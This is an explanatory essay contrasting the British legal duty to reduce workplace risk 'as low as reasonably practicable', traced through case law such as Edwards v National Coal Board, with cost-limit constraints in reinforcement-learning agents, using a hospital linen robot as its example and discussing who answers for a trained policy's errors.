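# ALARP as a Duty on Organizations and as a Constraint in an Agent's Objective

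## What is ALARP, and what is a safety constraint in a trained agent?

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is the standard that British health and safety law sets for employers and others whose work creates risks. They must reduce those risks until any further reduction would demand a sacrifice grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace health and safety regulator, enforces the standard in places as different as fairgrounds, laboratories and offshore oil platforms.

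In machine learning, a safety constraint is a limit that designers place on the average harm an agent may cause while it pursues a goal. An agent here is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. ALARP and safety constraints seem similar because both concern risk and neither requires it to be zero. A designer who wants a robot's risks to be ALARP may well use a constraint, and the company that runs the robot may assume that staying within the limit satisfies its legal duty.

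### The duty in British law

The general duties are in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires employers to ensure their workers' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty covers things an employer does or provides: machinery and systems of work, the handling and storage of substances, training and supervision, and maintenance of the workplace and its entrances and exits. Section 3 protects anyone else the business may affect, such as visitors and neighbours. Other sections bind those who control premises or who design, make or supply equipment. None of these sections sets a numerical limit on risk.

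Most of the other duties in the Act and its regulations carry the same qualification, according to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*. The chapter also notes that the general duties create no rights in civil proceedings, so an injured worker cannot sue for breach of them. Enforcement is left to public regulators such as HSE, which can order improvements, stop dangerous work and, in England and Wales, prosecute, according to its current account of how it regulates. Its prosecutions led to over 300 convictions in 2024/25, and the courts can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison.

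An employer can breach section 3 without an accident happening, because the courts have read "risk" there as the possibility of danger rather than actual danger. The ruling appears in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which the regulator, HSE, explains how it makes decisions. Someone may also be hurt even though the employer did everything the law asks, because some risk remains in any activity that continues.

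The statutory phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" is abbreviated as SFAIRP, but risk specialists prefer the term ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, treats the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, which must use the wording of the law.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

Parliament was using "reasonably practicable" long before 1974, and the meaning that HSE still applies comes from a claim that a miner's widow brought in the 1940s. Her husband, Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery mass that does not bind to the material next to it, in this case a fossilized tree. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, and excused them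 only if they proved that doing so was not reasonably practicable.

Gilles (2002) sets out the arguments on both sides in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing*. The widow argued that the whole road should have had timber supports, as part of it did, and that these would have prevented the accident. The National Coal Board replied that there had been no sign of the defect, and that propping or lining every road in every mine would be an impossible burden. Her lawyers answered that expense was irrelevant, and even that evidence of the cost of labour and timber was inadmissible.

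The trial judge found for the Board, but the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision. All three appeal judges accepted that a disproportionate cost could excuse an owner. The Board lost because it had not proved that the cost was disproportionate.

The test still in use is Lord Justice Asquith's, under which "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident, the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice that the safety measures would involve, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence if they can show "a gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

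Asquith was building on Lord Atkin's judgment in *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), a case about mine machinery left unguarded for a few minutes during a repair. Atkin thought the owner was not at fault because the trouble of any other protection was "so disproportionate" to so short an exposure. Asquith's version requires gross disproportion, and how much disproportion counts as gross depends partly on the size of the initial risk. Gilles points out that where a statute used only "practicable", without "reasonably", the courts came to require every feasible precaution whatever its cost.

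The judges disagreed about what to weigh. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where Edwards died. It was four hundred yards long, the owners had already secured the sides along roughly half of it, and he saw no reason why they could not have done the rest. Lord Justice Tucker would also have considered the owner's obligations as a whole. The Board had taken over the nation's mines less than a year before the accident, and Tucker suggested that it could have defended itself with evidence of a plan to secure all the roads, starting with some areas, that had not yet reached this pit. The Board offered no such evidence. Asquith found the evidence insufficient whether he considered the single road or all the mines.

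CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a short summary of the case, reports that the Board's officials had "never applied their minds" to whether they could support the road. The burden was on the Board to show that timbering every road in the country was out of all proportion to the danger. The Board may have been right about that, but nobody had weighed one against the other.

HSE infers from the case a presumption that the duty holder, the person or organization legally responsible for the risk, should take the measure. The duty holder is excused only by showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under the Edwards test, unlike in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure can therefore be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits. HSE's guide gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees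 is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

### The three bands

HSE does use numbers, in what it calls the tolerability of risk framework. It first published the framework in 1988, for nuclear power stations, and extended it to hazards at work in general in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. The framework sorts risks into three bands. The figures below are yearly chances of death for an individual.

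| Band | Yearly risk of death | HSE's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Rule the activity out, whatever its benefits, unless changes reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided the duty holder assesses it properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it |
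| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 for workers and public alike | Usually ask for nothing more, unless reasonably practicable measures are available |

The stricter upper limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE has a separate criterion for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE describes all these figures as guidelines to apply with common sense, and public concern about a hazard can override them.

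The upper limits seldom affect what an employer must do. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rates in the most dangerous British industries were 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Even the highest of these rates is about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. The average employer in these industries would have had nothing more to do if the law required only staying under the limit.

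The duty also applies to risks at the bottom of the table. HSE would not usually press for further reductions once a risk is broadly acceptable, but under the same paragraph of the document, duty holders must still reduce risks wherever it is reasonably practicable. The one-in-a-million figure is a guide to where the regulator should focus its effort, and does not exempt an employer who has a cheap and effective measure available.

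The bands describe decision-making inside HSE and are not a rule that companies must follow. HSE explains this in the preface to the 2001 document and repeats in its current account that the framework "is not guidance for dutyholders", though some industry bodies use it for their own decisions. HSE adds that the framework's principles have not changed, but they may change for nuclear work. In March 2026 the government told the UK Parliament that it would convene an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework in that sector. The panel was due to report by June 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. The government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation.

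### The limit in a trained agent

The agent in this comparison is trained by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. In the field's usual notation, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) follows, the agent is in a state *s* at each step and takes an action *a*. The reward, *r*, is a number that measures how well the action served the goal. The policy, π, is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that the policy collects as much reward as possible.

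To bring harm into the picture, designers add a second number, the cost signal *c*, and keep it apart from the reward. Take a robot that carries linen around a hospital. Its reward might be one point for each delivery, and its cost might be 1 whenever it bumps into someone and 0 otherwise. The training problem is then:

```
maximize over π:   E[ Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ]
subject to:        E[ Σ γ^t · c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d
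```

The first line is the goal. Here *t* counts the steps, and Σ adds up the rewards over all of them. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. E is the expected value, the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π, since neither the hospital corridor nor the policy is fully predictable. The second line takes the same expected sum for cost and requires it to be at most *d*, the risk limit, which researchers also call a cost budget. If γ is close to 1, the left-hand side of the second line is roughly the expected number of collisions in a run.

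That second line reflects several choices. The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it with many harmless runs and a few very bad ones. It excludes harm that the cost signal does not record, such as a near miss that frightens a patient. The formula also takes *d* as given, whether someone chose the value after long thought or kept the default setting.

The obvious alternative is to subtract harm from the reward at a fixed price, so that training maximizes *r* − λ*c*, with λ set in advance. This can look like the same thing in a different notation, and some training methods do enforce a limit by adjusting such a price, the multiplier, until expected cost comes down to *d*. A price that never moves behaves quite differently. Suppose the hospital robot has only three policies to choose from, and that a collision costs five points under the fixed penalty:

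| Policy | Reward | Expected collisions | Reward minus penalty | Reward minus penalty, deliveries worth double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 4 | 80 | 180 |
| Moderate | 88 | 2 | 78 | 166 |
| Moderate, slowing at blind corners | 87 | 0.2 | 86 | 173 |

With a risk limit of 2 and no penalty, training selects the moderate policy, which has the higher reward of the two that comply. Slowing at blind corners would remove nine-tenths of the collisions and lower the reward by one point, but once expected cost is at or below *d*, reducing it further earns no reward. With the penalty and no limit, training selects the policy that slows at corners. If the hospital gets busier and the designers double the value of a delivery, training instead selects the fast policy, which has four collisions and would have violated the limit, because the reward from the extra deliveries now outweighs the penalty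 for the extra collisions.

So a fixed penalty sets no ceiling on harm, while a limit gives the agent no reason to reduce harm further once it is met. HSE made much the same complaint about regulators' criteria, noting that weighing costs against benefits does not by itself put an upper bound on risk. This is one reason why the tolerability framework has a limit at the top and a weighing of costs underneath. A designer can copy that arrangement by training with both a limit and a penalty. This would be a better objective than either alone, but still a different kind of thing from the duty in the 1974 Act.

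### Duty, property and constraint

A duty governs what a person or organization must do, and they can perform it or break it. A level of risk is a property of a system. If the chance of a fatal fall in a certain mine road is 1 in 20,000 per year, that is a fact about the road, regardless of who owns it or what they have done. A constraint is a condition on a policy π, met when the policy's expected cost is at or below *d*. If the constraint is not met, training has not produced what the designers asked for, but that is not in itself an offence, just as meeting the constraint does not establish that anyone has complied with the law.

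The phrase "the risk is ALARP" makes the three easy to confuse. HSE's guide for its staff uses it when it speaks of deciding "whether a risk is ALARP". A few paragraphs later, the guide says inspectors have to judge whether duty holders "have reduced their risks ALARP" and so obeyed the law. The second wording includes the duty holder and the act of reducing the risk. The first omits both and turns ALARP into an adjective for a risk, much like "low" or "negligible". The abbreviation encourages this reading because "as low as" describes the risk and sounds like a place on a scale, whereas "so far as" in the statute goes with the verb "ensure" and sets how far the employer must go.

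The shorthand "the risk is ALARP" causes little confusion among people who know the Edwards test. They understand it to mean that this duty holder could take no further measure without a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. Someone new to the field will more naturally read it as a statement about the level of risk rather than about measures. A level of risk can be written as a number and used as *d*, so a policy that keeps within *d* will then seem to have made the risk ALARP.

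The inference fails at the first step. Two mine roads might each carry a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a fatal fall. On the first, an afternoon's work with timber already stacked beside the road would halve the risk. On the second, the only remaining improvement is to close the pit and dig a new one. The second road's risk may well be ALARP, but the first road's is not, even though the two risks are equal. The difference is the cost of the next measure, which the risk figure does not include. Therefore no value of *d*, however small, can mean "as low as reasonably practicable" in general.

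British law sometimes uses a numerical ceiling. When HSE wrote *Reducing risks, protecting people*, the regulations on hazardous substances set a maximum exposure limit for some of the most harmful substances, such as those with no identifiable safe level. Employers had to keep exposure within the limit and reduce it as far below the limit as was reasonably practicable. An employer who kept the air in a workshop exactly at the limit while a cheap extractor fan sat unused in the storeroom would have met the first requirement but broken the second.

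## Who owes the duty, and can it be handed on?

A hospital that runs a linen robot probably didn't build it. One company may have made the machine, another may have trained its policy, and a third may service it under contract. If the robot knocks down a visitor, each of them can blame the others. Under the 1974 Act, several organizations can owe duties over the same risk, so nobody has to settle which one is really responsible. Each can pay someone else to do its safety work but must still answer for the result.

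### Who owes what

HSE counts whoever creates a risk as a duty holder, so there are often several duty holders at once, with duties under different sections of the Act.

| Section | Who | What the law requires | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Employers | Ensure their workers' health, safety and welfare, so far as is reasonably practicable | The hospital, towards nurses and porters |
| 3 | Employers | Run the business so that it does not expose others to risk, so far as is reasonably practicable | The hospital, towards patients and visitors |
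| 6 | Designers, makers, importers and suppliers of articles for use at work | Make the article safe, so far as is reasonably practicable; test it; pass on safety information | The robot's maker and seller |
| 7 | Employees | Take reasonable care of themselves and others, and cooperate with the employer | A porter who overrides the robot's speed setting |
| 37 | Directors and managers | Answer personally for a company's offence that they consented to, connived at or let happen through neglect | An executive who knew that the brakes were failing |

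Section 37 can make a senior person guilty alongside the company, but it adds no separate safety duty. Not knowing about the breach is not always a defence. In *Regina v P Ltd and Another*, a 2007 case about a child hurt by a load that fell from a forklift truck, the Court of Appeal held that it was enough if something had given the company's officer reason to enquire. It rejected a judge's earlier ruling that the prosecution must show that the officer knew of the breach.

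The current text of section 6, *General duties of manufacturers etc. as regards articles and substances*, covers the times when someone at work is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining the article. According to HSE's guidance on workplace products, section 6 applies only where no more specific product law does. Most new machinery falls under the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations instead. These require the machine to meet a list of essential safety requirements, and the maker to compile a technical file showing how it does so.

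Those regulations also bind businesses that build machinery for their own use or substantially modify existing machinery. A hospital that retrained its robot's policy might therefore take on a manufacturer's obligations as well as its own. HSE's guidance does not cover retraining, and it is hard to say in general when changing a neural network's weights substantially modifies the machine.

The Court of Appeal's *R v EGS Ltd* (2009) shows how duties overlap. In 2006 a nine-year-old boy leaned through the gap beside an electric gate at a new block of flats and pressed the exit button on the inside of the pillar. The gate opened and crushed him. The Crown charged three firms under section 3: the main contractor, the firm that made and installed the gates, and Electric Gate Services (EGS), a small company that fitted the parts that opened them electronically.

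EGS's only director had agreed where the button should go, but said he had no part in the later change to the pillar that left a 160-millimetre gap. He had seen the gap but not recognized it as a hazard. The trial judge dismissed the section 3 charge against EGS, partly because he saw no sufficient connection between its conduct and the accident. The Court of Appeal reinstated the charge. It held that the prosecution had to prove only that the way EGS ran its business had exposed people to a more than trivial or fanciful risk, not that EGS had caused the death. A child could reach the button through the gap, and that was enough to require EGS to answer the charge. EGS could still try to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable, but it could not have the charge dismissed on the ground that other firms had also influenced the gate's final form.

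### Handing on the work

Lord Hope explained in *R v Chargot* (2008), which the Court of Appeal followed in the EGS case, that sections 2 and 3 "describe a result which the employer must achieve or prevent". The employer must keep people from being exposed to risk, and appointing competent people does not by itself perform that duty. If those appointed expose people to risk, the employer is in breach unless nothing more was reasonably practicable.

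The Associated Octel case tested this with an outside contractor. Octel ran a large chemical plant at Ellesmere Port, and in June 1990, while the plant was shut for maintenance, it had a specialist firm repair the lining of a tank. *Employer guilty over injury to contractor* (The Independent, 1996) reports that one of the firm's workers, a Mr Cuthbert, was cleaning the lining with acetone from an old paint bucket when his light bulb broke and set fire to the vapour, burning him badly.

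Octel argued that the repair firm had done the work, and that Octel had no right to control how an independent contractor did its job. The House of Lords rejected this in 1996. Lord Hoffmann thought the argument confused vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for someone else's wrong, with section 3, which imposes a duty on the employer itself in how it conducts its own business. Having the tank repaired was part of running a chemical plant. An employer who brings in a contractor for such work must therefore stipulate whatever reasonably practicable conditions are needed to avoid the risk.

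Octel did have a system for this. Contractors had to describe each job on a form and get a permit from Octel's engineers, who would consider what precautions the job needed. The prosecution showed that the engineers operated the system perfunctorily. Octel had given Cuthbert protective clothing and a face mask, but no closed container for the acetone, no special lamp and no forced ventilation for the tank. Octel was convicted even though the permit system was sensible as designed.

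An employer that lacks control over a contractor still owes the duty, but may have to do less to meet it. In its earlier ruling against Octel, which it quoted in *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998), the Court of Appeal accepted that an employer often hires a specialist for knowledge it lacks and cannot be expected to supervise the specialist closely. Sometimes it may not be reasonably practicable to do more than rely on the contractor.

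The same reasoning applies to an employer's own staff. In *Regina v Swan Hunter Shipbuilders Ltd* (1982), after a fire that killed eight workers, the court held that section 2 requires an employer to take reasonably practicable steps to protect its employees from what contractors do.

British Steel hired two men, on a labour-only basis, to move a heavy section of steel platform at its Sheffield plant, and put one of its own engineers in charge of the method and supervision. The section fell and killed one of the men. British Steel argued in its defence that its "directing mind", meaning the senior people who count as the company itself for some legal purposes, had not been involved.

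That defence came from *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a consumer law case in which the House of Lords treated a supermarket manager as "another person", separate from the company, so Tesco could blame the manager's default. The Court of Appeal refused to apply this reasoning to the 1974 Act. It said that doing so would "drive a juggernaut through the legislative scheme", because large companies with many dangerous operations could nearly always show that head office played no part in an accident. The court held that section 3 is an absolute prohibition, subject to reasonable practicability.

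An employer can therefore hand on the work, and can agree with a contractor who will bear the cost if something goes wrong, but it remains answerable to the regulator and the criminal courts. If a hospital's contract made a robot supplier "responsible for all safety matters", the supplier might have to pay a compensation claim, but HSE could still prosecute the hospital.

### A worker's isolated error

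British Steel's lawyers had warned that the court's reading would make a company guilty of a crime whenever an employee dropped a spanner near a visitor. The court replied that nobody would prosecute such a case, or that a judge would impose no punishment. This is not very satisfying, because the company would still be guilty and would have to rely on prosecutors and judges to be sensible.

Two later decisions gave a better answer. In *R v Gateway Foodmarkets* (1996), the Court of Appeal held that a company has broken its duty unless all reasonable precautions have been taken "by the company or on its behalf", so a failure by a store's management counted against the company. LCCSA's *R v Gateway Foodmarkets Ltd* (1996), a case note from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, summarises the ruling as holding that the failure need not be at head office. The judges did not decide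 whether a company breaks its duty when only a junior worker is at fault.

That question reached the Court of Appeal in the Nelson case. Nelson Group Services was a national gas company with 800 to 900 fitters and its own training centre. At a house in Petersfield, its fitters installed a cooker without testing properly for leaks, and the householders smelled gas the same day. At a house in Swindon, another fitter disconnected a dangerous gas fire and left the pipe uncapped. The prosecution accepted that the company had trained, instructed and equipped these fitters properly, but juries convicted it under section 3 in both cases.

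The Octel decision ruled out the company's first argument, that a fitter's negligence was not part of the company "conducting its undertaking". The court accepted the second, that a company may have done everything reasonably practicable even though its fitter did the job badly. An employer can establish this by proving that it did everything reasonably practicable to see that the worker had the right skill and instruction, a safe system of work, adequate supervision and safe equipment. The court did not think the public needed more from the employer, partly because careless fitters can themselves be prosecuted.

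The court upheld the Petersfield conviction, with its £250 fine, because the jury had been asked whether the company had done all that was reasonably practicable and had not been persuaded that it had. It quashed the Swindon conviction because the judge had in effect told the jury that an uncapped pipe was enough to convict. Although the faulty gas work was similar in both cases, the offence depended on what the company had done beforehand, which the Swindon jury never properly considered.

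The government soon tried to narrow this defence. Under Regulation 21 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999*, an employer has no defence in criminal proceedings "by reason of any act or default" of an employee, or of a person appointed to help the employer with safety. The law firm CMS reports in *Health and Safety at Work Act* that the regulation was meant to correct a perceived failure to implement a European directive and to reverse the Nelson decision.

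In 2006, however, the Court of Appeal held that a company asking a jury to find that it had done all that was reasonably practicable must be allowed to present evidence that it had taken all reasonable steps to eliminate the risk, according to LCCSA's *R v HTM Ltd* (2006). This ruling is compatible with regulation 21. An employer who did everything reasonably practicable has not broken the duty, so it needs no defence that regulation 21 could take away. If the employer left out a reasonable precaution, it has broken the duty and the worker's mistake is no excuse.

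Later cases have kept this exception narrow. Local Government Lawyer's *Controlled risks* discusses an accident in a sweet-making machine at Tangerine and another beside a dual carriageway involving Veolia workers. Tangerine would not have been cleared just because its worker had put himself in danger, or Veolia just because a passing driver had made an error. Machines that trap people and traffic that hits roadside workers are risks of the business, and the employer has to show that it took every reasonably practicable step against them.

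### When the one who errs is a trained policy

None of these cases involved a machine that had learned its behaviour, so everything in this part is reasoning by analogy. A policy is not a legal person, so it owes no duty under section 7 and a court cannot fine it. Its errors matter legally for what they imply about the people and companies around it, which depends on whether a court would see the policy as more like an employee, a contractor or a piece of equipment.

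It is easy to compare the policy to an employee because we already say that someone trains it, supervises it and sends it out to work. A hospital might argue that it bought a well-trained robot, that the robot made one mistake in a million corridor crossings, and that the situation is therefore the same as in the Nelson case.

I doubt that this would get the hospital very far.

Nelson's fitter was one of more than 800 people, and his lapse was no evidence that the others left pipes uncapped. But 800 robots running the same policy share its faults. If one robot fails to slow at a blind corner when the floor is wet, the others would probably do the same there, so an apparently isolated error may be a defect of the whole fleet. The Nelson court was also reassured that the fitter himself could be prosecuted, which is not possible with a policy.

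Some of a policy's errors may still be rare and unpredictable. A hospital that had tested the robot, limited its speed, monitored its performance and acted on near misses might well show that nothing more was reasonably practicable. But that is the ordinary defence, which the hospital could also use if a well-maintained brake failed without warning, and calling the robot careless would not strengthen it.

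The company that trained the policy resembles a contractor more than the policy itself does. Like the firm that repaired Octel's tank, the developer has specialist knowledge that its customer lacks, and the hospital may have to rely on it for things the hospital cannot check, such as how training weighed collisions against deliveries. The hospital can still ask for test results from corridors like its own, require notice before any update, and insist on a way to stop every robot at once. If nobody at the hospital reads the results and notices, it will have repeated Octel's mistake with the permits.

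That leaves equipment, which seems the closest match for the policy. A robot is machinery, so it falls under section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* whether gears or a neural network steer it. The match is imperfect because a software update can change the policy's behaviour overnight while the machine looks the same. An employer who treats the policy as equipment should therefore treat a significant update more like a new machine than like routine maintenance.

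Regulation 21 mentions employees and appointed safety advisers but not machines. An employer would gain little from the omission, because the duties in sections 2 and 3 contain no separate exception for faulty equipment. The employer would still have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

### Where regulators place the duty for AI

HSE's current statement on AI starts from the principle that those who create risks are best placed to control them. HSE considers that the 1974 Act applies whatever technology an employer uses, because the Act sets goals without prescribing methods. Anyone whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must carry out a risk assessment and put in place controls, including controls against cyber attacks, to reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE hopes AI will eventually stop being a novel risk and be managed like any other.

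HSE's board took the same position in January 2026. According to the minutes, HSE inspectors were alert to duty holders' use of AI, but the law leaves it to duty holders to identify and manage the risks.

This is clear about the employer who uses AI but less clear about the company that made it. HSE also regulates the design, manufacture and supply of workplace products that contain AI, but it does not explain in its statement how responsibility divides when a supplier trains a policy and a customer deploys it. HSE may give more detail in 2026/27, when it plans to publish new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI and to work with the Office for Product Safety and Standards on a review of product safety law that includes AI. It will also study how relying on AI for thinking tasks affects people's performance in major-hazard industries.

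Australia has put into statute the rules that British judges developed case by case. Section 14 of the model Work Health and Safety Act, which most Australian states and territories have adopted, provides that a duty cannot be transferred to another person. Several people can hold the same duty, and each must perform it as far as they can influence and control the matter. A contract term that purports to transfer a duty is void.

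In November 2025 the New South Wales government introduced a bill that built on that scheme. The bill covered "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI and online platforms. It required businesses to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that work allocated by such a system does not put workers' health and safety at risk. A business had to consider, for instance, whether the system created excessive workloads or unreasonable surveillance. The bill placed this duty on the business using the system, regardless of who wrote the software.

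### Developers who pass liability on

Putting the duty on the user works badly if the user is a hospital and the developer is one of the world's largest companies. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to those who deploy their systems. Deployers often have fewer resources and are badly placed to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to fall on those best able to prevent harm, and called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

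The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, so its criticism does not apply directly to injuries at work. Its claim that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems" is too strong for the 1974 Act, because section 6 targets designers and makers. It also covers importers, which helps when the maker is abroad.

The committee's complaint is easier to recognize in private law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on accidental harm caused by AI. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects courts to adapt existing doctrines by analogy and contract to be the main way of allocating liability. If so, the party with more bargaining power will often set the terms. *AI liability clarified* summarizes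 the statement as saying that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement is not legally binding, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies.

The criminal duties cannot be bargained away like this, but they could still leave some faults that no one answers for. Suppose the hospital's robot runs on a general-purpose model whose developer discloses little about its training. The hospital owes the duty, but for faults it had no means of finding, it may be able to show that relying on the developer was all that was reasonably practicable. Whether anyone then answers for those faults depends on whether the developer has a duty of its own.

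A model's developer might have a duty under section 6, if a court accepted that a model supplied as a file or over a network is an "article for use at work". Section 3 may be a more promising basis for a duty, because it covers anyone whom an employer's business exposes to risk, and a developer is an employer. EGS had to answer for a gate with a gap that it said others had created, at a block of flats it did not run. A company that trains a policy specifically to steer hospital robots seems to be in a fairly similar position. The developer of a general-purpose model is in a less similar one, since it may not know that anyone has put its model in a robot. The committee's worry seems to me well founded in that case.

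Even then, it would not be enough for the hospital to show that the model was opaque. It could still cap the robot's speed, keep it out of crowded corridors, or choose a supplier willing to disclose more. If those measures fell short, it could go back to moving the linen by hand.

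## By what knowledge, and at what date, is the duty judged?

A court judges the duty by what the duty holder could have worked out before the accident, from what people then knew about the danger and ways of reducing it. In the Edwards case, which concerned a mine owner, Lord Justice Asquith placed the weighing "at a point of time anterior to the accident". This rules out judging by hindsight, when it is usually easy to name the precaution that would have prevented the accident.

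Lord Mance reviewed the later case law, including Marshall v Gotham (1954), in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011), a dispute about factory noise. In Marshall, a fall of roof killed a miner in an accident much like the one that killed Joseph Edwards, but this time the owner won. The cause was "slickenside", an unusual geological condition that nobody could detect before a fall. The claimant argued that the owner could have propped every roof in the mine. The House of Lords rejected this argument because the danger was very rare, and the props would have required considerable trouble and expense while giving only partial protection and a false sense of security.

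Lord Oaksey, one of the judges in that case, fixed the date more exactly. He agreed that the relevant assessment is the best one that could be made "immediately prior to the accident". Anything the mine owner learned between opening the mine, or last assessing its risks, and the accident therefore counts. If a machine trained in January causes an accident in September, the eight months of test results, complaints and warnings count too.

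### How likely the accident looked

The "quantum of risk" in the Edwards test includes the likelihood of harm. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), a flash fire had killed a contractor's worker while a paint-spray booth at a car plant was being cleaned. The contractor's men had ignored the agreed precautions. An inspector prosecuted Austin Rover under section 4 of the 1974 Act, which covers those who control premises, and the House of Lords found for the company. Lord Goff explained that likelihood is "an important element in the equation", to be weighed against the means of eliminating the risk, including their cost. An occupier can weigh likelihood only as it appears in advance, so Austin Rover did not have to guard against misuse of the booth that it had no reason to expect.

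The prosecution tried to keep foreseeability out of the case against Hatton Traffic Management (HTM). In January 2002 two of its workers, Fred Cook and John Crimmins, had to move a mobile lighting tower away from roadworks. They were experienced and in no hurry. The accepted practice was to lower the lights, retract the stabilisers and tow the tower with a van. Instead, they moved it upright and it hit overhead power lines, killing them both. HTM had trained its staff about power lines, and signs on the towers warned against moving them while raised.

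According to CMS, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2006 that HTM could put before the jury evidence of its precautions and of how unlikely the accident had seemed. The judges followed Lord Goff, and the House of Lords declined to hear a further appeal by HSE. At the trial in 2008, the judge accepted that the jury should assess reasonable practicability by considering whether there was an appreciable risk, how likely it was to lead to harm, what the company had already done about it, and how effective and costly further measures would have been. The jury unanimously acquitted HTM. CMS's *R v HTM reasonable practicability examined* explains that employers should expect workers to take shortcuts that benefit them. But dragging a three-quarter-tonne tower upright for 15 metres was harder than lowering it, and neither side could explain why the men had done it.

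ETUI-REHS, a European trade union research institute, objected that the appeal judges had ignored measures that protect everyone at once, such as towers shorter than the power lines or a different site layout. This is a good objection to relying on training alone, because a shorter tower also protects a worker whose behaviour nobody can predict. It is a weaker objection to the appeal ruling, because the judges decided only what evidence the jury could hear, and HTM still had to persuade the jury that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

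### What the duty holder ought to have known

Lawyers count what a person ought to have known, called constructive knowledge, as well as what they actually knew. Otherwise, an employer could avoid the duty by never asking questions.

Section 18 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act defines "reasonably practicable" as what is, "or was at a particular time", reasonably able to be done to ensure health and safety. The duty holder must weigh all relevant matters, including how likely the risk is, how much harm it might do, and which ways of reducing it are available and suitable. These matters also include what the person "knows, or ought reasonably to know" about the hazard or risk and about ways of eliminating or minimising it. The duty holder considers cost last, and must then assess whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

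An employer can therefore be at fault for not knowing about the danger or for not knowing about the remedy. A warehouse company may know that its trucks could hit people. If every trade magazine has been advertising a cheap sensor that prevents this, the company cannot excuse itself by saying it never heard of the sensor.

British judges reached a similar position in negligence, the civil law on carelessness. In a 1968 case, Mr Justice Swanwick said that a reasonable and prudent employer may follow an established practice unless it is clearly bad. But where knowledge is developing, the employer must "keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it". An employer who knows more about a risk than the average employer may also have to take more precautions against it.

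### Baker and the noise limit

Mrs Baker went to work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, when she was 15. She lost some of her hearing because of 18 years' exposure to noise of about 85 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day. A government code of practice published in 1972 recommended a maximum of 90 decibels. Each increase of 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, so her factory was well within the limit. But the code warned that the limit would not remove all risk, because some people's ears are more easily damaged. By 1976, an employer with expert help could use published standards to estimate the risk below 90 decibels.

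She claimed in negligence and under section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make and keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts agreed that the noise had contributed to her hearing loss but disagreed widely about when employers should have started protecting people like her.

| Court | Average employers, in negligence | Better-informed employers, in negligence | Under the Factories Act |
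|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge (2007), restored by the Supreme Court majority (2011) | January 1990 | January 1985 | No earlier than in negligence |
| Court of Appeal (2009) | January 1988 | Late 1983 | January 1978 |
| Supreme Court dissenters (2011) | Late 1970s | Late 1970s | 1978 |

The Court of Appeal had reached its 1978 date by treating safety as fixed. On that view, if 85 decibels damages hearing, a workplace that loud was never safe, whatever people thought at the time. The Supreme Court rejected this by three to two. "There is no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety," Lord Mance wrote. He thought the Court of Appeal's approach would have judges apply the standards of their own day to the past. The code was official and clear, so an average employer could rely on it until the late 1980s, when a consultation paper made a stricter European directive widely known. The trial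 judge had allowed employers two years after that to act, and Mrs Baker lost her claim.

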